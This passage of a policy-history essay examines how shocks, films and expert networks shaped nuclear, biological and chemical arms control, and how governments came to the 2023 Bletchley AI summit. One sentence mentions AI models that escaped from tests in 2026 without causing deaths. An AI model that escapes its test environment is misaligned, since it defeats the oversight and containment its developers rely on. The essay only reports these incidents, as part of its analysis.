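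The intervals fit Kingdon's claim but don't prove it. Governments tend to finish drafts on subjects where they disagree least, so an agreement based on an existing draft may come quickly because it requires little of them. Also, every event in the table ended in an agreement, so the table can't show how often an existing draft failed to lead to one.

### Reagan's two films

President Reagan became interested in computer security after watching a film, before any disaster had occurred. On 4 June 1983 he saw *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen. According to the journalist Kaplan (2016), Vessey came back a week later and said that "the problem is much worse than you think".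 In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

Documents confirm that Reagan watched *WarGames* and that the directive was issued. TWZ's *War Games, The Film That Inspired Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* links to the Reagan Library's list of films he watched, and the directive is now public. The exchange with Vessey comes from Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. Most later versions, including New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, rely on the book for the exchange, so they don't add independent evidence.

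The directive had other origins. It replaced one that President Carter had issued in 1977 to protect telecommunications, largely because of Soviet eavesdropping. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about break-ins to shared computers since 1967, and the film's writers had consulted him. In the summer of 1983 the FBI identified a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at Los Alamos and elsewhere. The film probably made the president ask a question that specialists were ready to answer. Without the film, the specialists might still have obtained a similar directive, though perhaps later.

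On 10 October 1983, Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. ABC broadcast it to about 100 million Americans six weeks later. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed". The diary is better evidence of his mood than of a change in his policy, since he wrote in the same entry that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

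Reagan proposed eliminating land-based intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, two years before he saw the film, but Moscow didn't accept until Mikhail Gorbachev was in power. Admirers of the film connect it with the treaty of December 1987, in which the two leaders abolished these missiles. The director, Nicholas Meyer, has called the popular story that Reagan sent him a telegram thanking the film for its part a myth. In the months after the screening, officials also briefed Reagan on American plans for nuclear war, and he later learned that some Soviet leaders had feared that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, was cover for a real attack. Nobody can separate the film's influence from that of the briefings.

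Kingdon would have counted both screenings as focusing events, because he included powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience as well as disasters. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, would exclude symbols and personal experience, since neither happens at a definite time and place that everyone knows about. His narrower definition seems more useful here, because a president's private alarm may start a review but puts no pressure on Congress or another government.

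### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

According to President Clinton's memoirs, Craig Venter, a geneticist who ran a gene-sequencing institute, urged him in late December 1997 to read *The Cobra Event*, a new novel by Richard Preston about a scientist who attacks New York with an engineered virus. Clinton then asked officials and members of Congress what they thought of the book, and a senior Pentagon official called its plot "theoretically plausible".

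On 10 April 1998 Clinton and much of his cabinet met seven outside experts, including Venter and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. The White House's *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (1998) lists the participants and refers to the president's "longstanding interest" in the subject, but doesn't mention the novel. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1998), held the same day, Clinton's spokesman said the meeting had not been designed to make decisions. The experts then proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years. On 22 May Clinton announced plans to stockpile medicines and vaccines, and in June he asked Congress for about $300 million more for defence against chemical and biological terrorism. The health department's budget for bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million to $173.1 million in a year.

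Critics and admirers both give Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* a large part in the Clinton administration's alarm about biological terrorism. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) dates that alarm from the moment the book reached the top of the president's reading list. Clinton himself gave the novel a smaller part. When two *New York Times* reporters asked him in January 1999 how he had become interested in the subject, he first cited the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Tokyo subway attack, the Oklahoma City bombing and the old Soviet weapons programmes, and only then the novel (*Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999). He also said that he had been raising the subject for six years, which would be well before Preston wrote the book.

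The record supports him on the timing. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo came in March 1995, after the sect had failed in earlier attempts to use biological weapons. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), the attack could have caused tens of thousands of casualties if the sect had made purer sarin and spread it better. In 1996 Congress authorised $42.6 million to prepare American cities for such attacks. The novel came out nearly three years after the Tokyo attack and more than a year after that law, so it may have hastened Clinton's decisions but can't have started the policy.

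### Wright's criticism

Susan Wright, a historian of science, thinks that officials and scientists built up the threat of bioterrorism well beyond the evidence. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, drew on government papers, memoirs and interviews with nine participants. She cites a survey of 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the twentieth century. Only 27 were confirmed cases of terrorists showing an interest in such agents, and they used them or tried to in just five. People were hurt in only one of those five, when followers of an Oregon cult put salmonella in salad bars in 1984. Hundreds fell ill, but none died.

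Specialists disagreed about what the Tokyo attack meant. Lederberg and Frank Young, a former head of federal medical emergency planning, thought terrorists had crossed a threshold. Richard Clarke, then at Clinton's White House, took a similar view and later cited the sect's failed biological attacks as evidence that terrorists had already begun to use such weapons. Brian Jenkins, who had directed research on terrorism at RAND, concluded from the same failures that these weapons were difficult to make and spread in quantity. The congressional auditors complained in 1997 that agencies were spending money without a sound assessment of the threat. Japan's government evidently drew a very different conclusion from Washington's. Although people had died there, it treated the attack mainly as a crime and did not outlaw the sect.

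According to Wright, the sceptics lost because their opponents shifted the debate from how likely an attack was to how bad one would be. Clarke's superior had advised him to frighten the cabinet into wanting to act. In March 1998 Clarke gathered about forty senior officials for a secret tabletop exercise, a discussion of an imaginary crisis. In the scenario, which a genetic engineer had supplied, a hybrid virus spread through California and the Southwest. The officials had little idea what to do, and nobody discussed whether terrorists could make such a virus.

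The novel and the expert advice were also less independent of each other than they looked. Richard Danzig, a former Pentagon official who had long worried about bioterrorism, helped Preston gain access to people in the government and suggested changes to the novel. Young and a veteran of the old American weapons programme advised Preston too. Young then helped to choose the experts who assured Clinton that the fears raised by the novel were plausible. Some of those experts also had money at stake. Venter recommended federal support for gene sequencing, and Thomas Monath was vice president of OraVax, a struggling company that wanted to make smallpox vaccine for the Pentagon. Barbara Rosenberg, the only expert who stressed international inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, had little effect.

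Wright makes a strong case that the administration heard mostly one side. Her argument from past attacks is weaker, because a few failures are weak evidence about a rare event that might kill a million people. Two decades later, the forecasts she criticised still look premature. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, concludes that terrorists after 2001 experimented only with crude weapons that killed few people. But it predicts that AI and synthetic biology will put engineered germs within terrorists' reach.

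### Dark Winter and the anthrax letters

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former officials and others gathered at Andrews Air Force Base for Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and three other institutions had written the scenario, which began with about twenty cases in Oklahoma. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine and soon ran short. When the exercise ended, thirteen days into the simulated epidemic, 16,000 people had smallpox and 1,000 had died.

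The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. In December 2001 the epidemiologists Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated from historical outbreaks that a patient would infect about four to six others before doctors took any measures. Because infections multiply, one patient would lead to 1,000 new cases in the third round of spread if each person infected ten others, but only 125 if each infected five. Players who faced a slower epidemic might have contained it. The exercise was good evidence that American leaders didn't know who had authority to do what, but it didn't reliably show how many people a real attack would kill.

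Several participants described Dark Winter to Congress in July 2001, but large sums followed only after anthrax letters were posted to news organisations and two senators that September and October. On 28 November the US government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002.

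Some of Dark Winter's organisers have said that they briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on it on 20 September 2001. That account rests mainly on their own recollections, and by then the attacks of 11 September had changed what officials were willing to believe. The vaccine order of November 2001 also grew out of an earlier contract. In September 2000, nine months before the exercise, the government had contracted for 40 million doses from OraVax, Monath's employer, and the later order went to OraVax's parent company. This fits Kingdon's model well, since a supplier and a plan were ready when the letters arrived. The letters also complicate the usual warning about foreign terrorists and rogue states, because the FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

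### Whether a near miss is enough

The missile crisis killed very few people, among them an American pilot whom a Soviet missile crew shot down over Cuba, but it led to two agreements within ten months. Other nuclear near misses led to no agreements. In November 1979 a training program loaded into an American warning computer made it falsely show a massive Soviet attack. The military found the mistake within minutes and built a separate centre for testing. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed a report of incoming American missiles. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, so it couldn't have been a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

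In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same choices in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier lucky escapes were more willing to take a risk with a Mars rover, apparently because they had learned that things turn out all right.

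In a later paper with Matthew Cronin, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), they found that people took fewer precautions against storms and floods when an earlier escape looked like proof of safety, and more when they saw how close it had come to disaster. This fits the contrast between 1962 and 1979. Kennedy and Khrushchev spent days thinking that they might be about to start a nuclear war, whereas a quickly corrected computer error could be taken as evidence that the safeguards worked. But no study seems to have measured whether near misses lead governments to sign agreements.

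Nuclear power offers the closest comparison between a near miss and a disaster. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died in the accident, but the public already feared reactors, and American regulators rewrote many of their safety rules. The international response was weaker. The IAEA expanded its safety work and published voluntary guidelines, which governments made binding only after the Chernobyl accident had killed people and contaminated other countries. The AI incidents of 2026, in which models escaped from tests without killing anyone, look more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl.

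## Why governments agreed on nuclear and biological controls, and when they did not

Alarm alone can't explain when governments agreed to control nuclear and biological weapons. The bombing of Hiroshima was a far greater shock than Chernobyl, and within six months the United Nations had set up a commission to control atomic energy, but its members never agreed on a plan. Governments didn't promise to stop the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968. Four years later they banned biological weapons, although no germ attack had shocked the world as Hiroshima had.

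### Owning the dangerous plants

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to draft a proposal for the UN. The committee brought in five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading thinker. The State Department published their work in March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

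*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspection alone could not control atomic energy. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. They would also often know less than the engineers they were watching. The report's first principle was therefore that countries must not carry out "intrinsically dangerous activities."

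A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, and the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Governments and companies could still run power stations under its licence, with fuel it supplied, and do most kinds of research. The Authority would spread its own plants over many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize plants too, so no country would start an arms race far ahead.

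Cheating would also be easier to recognise. Ordinary inspection allows national uranium mines, so inspectors have to find out where the ore goes, but under the Authority any mine that a government ran for itself would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority's staff would also study atomic explosives. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that they might otherwise not know enough to recognise a new threat.

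The plan relied partly on Oppenheimer's belief that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different weight, so that the fuel would still produce power but wouldn't explode. Some people took this for a complete safeguard, so a group of experts issued a statement, reprinted with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, about how much safety it could offer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the reliance on denaturing misguided. That criticism is fairer for plutonium than for uranium. Most nuclear power stations today use uranium too dilute for a bomb, and a government that wanted a bomb would first have to enrich it further. Nobody has found a practical equivalent for plutonium.

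The United States would have handed over its plants and knowledge in stages, and kept making bombs until the Authority existed. The consultants didn't say what would happen to the finished bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect the consultants were vague on purpose, because some supporters wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted the UN to have them.

### Baruch's changes and the vote of December 1946

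President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005), then presented a plan that differed from the consultants' in several ways.

Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that broke the rules, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to lose their veto on atomic matters. He left most mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet resources one of the first steps. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of how far its scientists had got and of how much uranium it had. Baruch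 was asking Moscow to give up both before Washington decided whether to go ahead. The United States could have withdrawn after the survey with all its bombs and much better information about its rival.

Baruch spent most of his effort on the veto, which Acheson and others thought was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would have to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rule. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

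Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan to ban atomic weapons. It would have kept the veto and required governments to destroy their bombs within three months and punish offenders under their own laws. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

On 30 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions amounted to a veto, because the Authority couldn't have worked without Soviet mines and consent.

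The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study published during the missile talks of the 1970s, describes the plan as "an early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were both negotiating for propaganda. The two judgements fit different people. Lilienthal's consultants clearly meant what they wrote, but Baruch's team wanted a deal only if the United States gave up very little, and Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb in August 1945. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, an internet forum post, says the opportunity ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949, which seems about three years too late.

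### Why the plan got a hearing

It is still remarkable that the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, officially proposed to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe name four conditions that helped. Many officials and voters expected atomic weapons to destroy cities in the next major war. A terrible war had just ended, and ordinary diplomacy seemed to have failed. Governments were already building new institutions, including the UN, and the United States was in a position to lead. The scientists who had made the bomb were famous, organised and mostly in favour of international control.

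These four conditions explain why people discussed the plan, but all of them were present when it failed. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, although the policymaking could have been much better. In January 1946, for example, American war planners assumed the country had 196 atomic bombs when it had about seven.

They give more weight to a problem that affects arms control generally, which is that an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal enough to endanger the other. It was reasonable for American officers to want to know what Soviet laboratories and factories were doing, and for Stalin to think that foreigners who learned this would also learn what to bomb. The order of the steps caused a similar difficulty, since whoever disclosed or disarmed first would be worse off if the process stopped halfway.

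Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they studied only one case and had relatively few Soviet sources. A different president or an earlier Soviet bomb might have changed the outcome, and we can't tell from one failure which obstacle mattered most.

### From ownership to inspection

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal. Governments would give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. No country would have to give up its bombs or its mines. Eisenhower hoped that the contributions would gradually reduce the stockpiles available for weapons. The United States could also give up material more easily than the Soviet Union, because the American stockpile was larger.

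That agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957, but it never became much of a bank for nuclear material because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. It became important mainly for inspecting plants owned by others, which Lilienthal's consultants had thought inadequate by itself.

Most of an inspector's work is a kind of bookkeeping. Inspectors compare the nuclear material that a plant ought to have with the material they can find:

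missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 kilograms left. If inspectors find 517, 3 are missing. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 8 kilograms might be enough for a first bomb, so the shortfall would need an explanation, but it could easily be a measuring error.

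Measurement errors become a serious problem in a very large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore add cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Even then, inspectors can only raise the alarm, because they have no power to stop a government that owns the plant and has decided to build a bomb.

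At first the agency inspected only the plants and materials covered by particular supply agreements or volunteered by governments, so a country could accept inspectors at one reactor and refuse them at another. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied on a promise of peaceful use but without international inspections.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963, five months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation*, the United States and the Soviet Union formed a tacit partnership against the spread of the bomb, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

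West Germany was the main obstacle to a nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, partly so that the Germans wouldn't want a bomb of their own. The Soviet Union thought the fleet would give the Germans one. After the United States dropped the idea, the two governments could write a treaty together, and they submitted identical drafts in August 1967.

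The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The nuclear powers promised not to help any other country get nuclear weapons. Countries that renounced these weapons had to let the IAEA inspect all their peaceful nuclear material, instead of only selected plants. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and got a promise that the nuclear powers would "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

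Baruch's plan would eventually have required the United States to give up its bombs and opened Soviet territory to an international body that owned nuclear facilities. The 1968 treaty required very little of the superpowers. It let both keep their weapons and sent inspectors mostly to other countries. India objected to the inequality and stayed out, as did Israel and Pakistan. North Korea joined, cheated and announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but the treaty was not the only reason. Alliances, American pressure and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one.

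Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND report that Hatz summarises, attribute the difference between 1946 and 1968 to mutual vulnerability. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb and saw the Baruch Plan as a way to keep it from getting one. By the 1960s each superpower could devastate the other. Neither could hope for a monopoly, and both stood to lose if more countries got the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is similarly unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in restraint.

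The argument explains well why Moscow changed its mind, but mutual vulnerability was only part of why agreement was possible. The superpowers were already vulnerable to each other when they were deadlocked over West Germany, and they agreed only when Washington gave way on the NATO fleet. They had also agreed on the IAEA in 1957, when Soviet forces could do much less damage to the United States than American forces could do to the Soviet Union. More than a hundred countries without nuclear weapons, which had no means of threatening the superpowers, eventually signed a treaty that froze their disadvantage. Many of them joined because they didn't want their neighbours to have the bomb, and some because an ally had promised to protect them.

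### Separating germs from gas

For most of the 1960s, diplomats in Geneva discussed chemical and biological weapons together, as the UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction had grouped them, without reaching an agreement. Armies had used gas and still kept thousands of tons of it, and the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In August 1968 Britain proposed to deal with biological weapons alone, and in July 1969 it offered a draft treaty. The Soviet Union objected that a separate ban would remove the pressure to act on chemical weapons. The fear was reasonable, since the ban on chemical weapons came more than twenty years later.

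Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, had been working on the problem in the United States since 1963, when he spent a summer at the government's arms control agency. When he visited the army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, an officer told him that germs would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason for the United States not to pursue them, because it already had the most expensive weapons in the world and would gain nothing by showing poorer countries how to kill as many people for less.

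Meselson helped organise a petition on chemical and biological weapons that about 5,000 scientists had signed by 1967. Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a paper on the Geneva Protocol that Meselson circulated privately that September, while officials were reviewing US policy on these weapons.

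The review began inside the government, with a request from the defence secretary, Melvin Laird. That request opens the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, part of the official record of American diplomacy. Congress had been asking awkward questions about Laird's chemical and biological programmes, especially after thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah in March 1968. Kissinger recommended a full study, and Nixon's officials ordered it in May 1969.

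On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons altogether, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He also supported the aims of the British draft. Kissinger's instructions to the departments, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, began by abolishing the joint term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and required officials to refer to two separate programmes. The army would keep its lethal chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs, and the new limits didn't apply to tear gas or herbicides. Nixon could give up biological weapons more easily once his officials had stopped treating them and chemical weapons as a single subject.

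The National Security Archive (2001), a research group in Washington, has published declassified papers on President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Officials doubted that germs were much use to a country with nuclear weapons. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, later recalled the president saying that if anyone used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". Diseases take days to develop, so they wouldn't stop an advancing army, and a change of wind could carry the germs to the wrong people. Defensive research could continue in any case. Officials also hoped that the announcement would discourage other countries and improve the government's image during the Vietnam War. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of germ warfare, but Nixon overruled them.

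Army tests suggest that the biological weapons Nixon gave up did work, contrary to the usual summary. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft released germs that infected monkeys across large areas of sea. The weapons probably would have worked against cities, but the United States already had another way to destroy cities. Meselson's advice also made more sense if the weapons worked, because other countries would then have wanted to copy them.

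### A ban without inspectors

In March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may still keep anthrax to test a vaccine, for example.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating may complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme. The Council did not approve the investigation Russia wanted. The original British draft of the convention went somewhat further. It would have had the UN secretary-general investigate reported uses of biological weapons, but negotiators removed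 that provision.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a biological weapons treaty without inspectors partly because Moscow had long refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. American officials also thought that inspectors would probably miss a small secret programme, since a brewery or a vaccine plant has much of the same equipment. Most important, Nixon had already decided to destroy American biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so from his point of view a Soviet promise that nobody could check was better than no promise. He could also rely on nuclear weapons if Moscow broke it.

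The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost at once. In 1973 and 1974 its government created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed germ weapons. The programme, which also included military laboratories, came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's senior managers, wrote after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspectors might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

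In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Meselson, who had helped bring about the ban, found this plausible for several years. In 1992 he took a team to the city and traced where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant, a pattern that infected meat would not have caused. By then Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had admitted that the military was to blame.

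In 1995 governments began to negotiate a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, received routine visits, and accepted an investigation if another member accused them of a violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, which ended the talks. The American delegate said that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. Drug companies had also objected that inspections could expose their secrets. That September, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which involved building a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

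The American objection was partly right, because visits to declared sites would probably have missed a small team in an undeclared one. But a programme of tens of thousands of people would have been much harder to hide, so the protocol might have been useful against the kind of violation that had already happened. American officials in 2001 had also come close to Stalin's position in 1946, because they feared what foreigners might learn more than they valued what they might learn themselves.

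### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that governments could accept inspections even for a technology with many civilian uses. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watched. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also inspects commercial plants that make or use certain chemicals. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none has ever done so.

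Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones, because an army needs tons of nerve agent for a large attack and can't grow it from a small sample. American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections and let officials rehearse them in their plants, partly because they didn't want the public to associate them with poison gas. Politics had also changed. Iraq had killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with gas in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev had dropped its objection to foreign inspectors in 1987.

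In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had finished destroying their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes in all. The record on undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
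|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the weapons | Nobody, after the last stage | Five states | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who runs plants that could make them | An international authority, for the most dangerous | Governments and companies | Governments and companies | Governments and companies |
| Checks | International ownership and inspection | IAEA inspectors, mainly in states without the bomb | None beyond complaints | OPCW inspectors |
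| Result | Never adopted | Nine nuclear powers today | A huge secret Soviet programme | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |

### Rival explanations

Fear of catastrophe does not explain these agreements well. Fear of the atomic bomb was intense in 1946, when governments failed to agree on controls, and few voters were thinking about germ warfare in 1972, when governments agreed to ban biological weapons. Fear led governments to discuss the bomb, and the fear that remained after the Cuban missile crisis probably helped the talks of the 1960s. But it could also make leaders less willing to disarm, as one would expect from Nathan Sears's account of the competition between national and human survival.

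The weapons' low military value explains more of why governments agreed. Nixon gave up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones, and by 1993 the great powers had little use for chemical weapons. Each treaty thus depended partly on a worse weapon that it did not cover. But this explanation can be circular, because people tend to judge a weapon's value by whether governments gave it up. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons but still spent heavily on biological ones. They may have signed the 1972 convention because, without inspectors, they could do so without giving anything up.

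The superpowers' wish to keep other states from acquiring these weapons fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty best, and it also fits Meselson's argument about cheap weapons. The Quincy Institute argues in a brief that nuclear cooperation still serves the strategic interests of Washington, Moscow and Beijing, although it has broken down in recent years. The wish to exclude others explains the chemical convention less well, because Russia and the United States had by far the largest declared stocks and had to destroy them. They did so at great expense, which suggests that they wanted a general ban for its own sake, or at least wanted to get rid of ageing weapons that were dangerous to store.

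A final possible explanation is the influence of expert networks. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share a view of a problem and whom governments consult about it. In 1992 Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control. He described how American strategists and scientists worked out, around 1960, that two enemies could make each other safer without disarming, by limiting the weapons that made striking first attractive. Some of them joined Kennedy's administration, and others took the idea to Soviet scientists at private conferences. Adler credits the network with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

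One episode supports him. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Kosygin was indignant because he saw nothing wrong with defending one's own people. Five years later his government signed the treaty. But by then Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and the Americans had started to build some of their own.

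Experts seem to have influenced what governments agreed to more than whether they agreed. Oppenheimer and his colleagues were far more famous in 1946 than Meselson was in 1969, and their plan was much more detailed than anything he wrote. But they were asking two rival governments to give up control of the most powerful weapon in the world, whereas Meselson was asking Nixon to give up a weapon that Nixon's own defence secretary was already struggling to defend in Congress.

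## How governments came to meet on advanced AI

Governments first met formally on the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England. The nuclear accident conventions of 1986 had followed Chernobyl, but no comparable disaster preceded this meeting. As late as March 2023, the British government, in a white paper on AI, had called existential risks high-impact but low-probability and said little else about them. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

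### How the warnings reached Rishi Sunak

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 put AI on the front pages, and public warnings followed. In March 2023 thousands of people, including well-known researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In April Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, wrote in the *Financial Times* that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy the human race. Officials had heard similar arguments for years from think tanks linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes preventing human extinction.

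On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people who knew about the meeting, reports that after a polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to a summit in November.

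The dates don't quite fit, because the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about the statement while the organisers were still collecting signatures, or the two sources may have combined separate conversations into one. But the participants confirmed in a joint statement, quoted by The Independent, that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

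In ITPro Today's account, Sunak announced the summit in Washington days after the letter came out. If he had already invited the company heads in May, the letter can't have given him the idea, though it must have made the summit easier to explain to President Biden. The companies' private access to Sunak probably mattered more than their public statement.

Sunak also had political reasons. The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* mentions the hope that hosting world leaders would make him look tech-savvy and able to take difficult long-term decisions. He was far behind in the polls, and Britain, outside the European Union, was looking for a role in regulating technology. These motives help explain why he held a summit instead of ordering a review, though they don't show that his concern was insincere.

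### Why the summit was about frontier AI

The UK government limited the summit to two kinds of risk from the most advanced models: misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over systems that no longer follow human intentions. It left out bias, privacy and copyright, which affected many more people at the time.

*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that other international forums, including the G7 and the OECD, were already working on other aspects of AI. This left few subjects for a host that wanted a distinct one. Extreme risks may also have been easier to discuss with China than privacy or censorship, because Beijing and Western governments disagree about what counts as harm in those areas.

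Experts gave the British government both the term "frontier" and people to work on AI safety. In July 2023 researchers from two British think tanks, OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft published a paper on regulating "frontier" models. One of the think tanks presented it in Downing Street to the prime minister's AI advisers. Hogarth became chairman of a government taskforce that ministers had set up in April mainly to build British AI capability. He shifted its focus to safety, and in September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. These experts look like an epistemic community, and a closely connected one, since several of the taskforce's partners received money from the same foundation.

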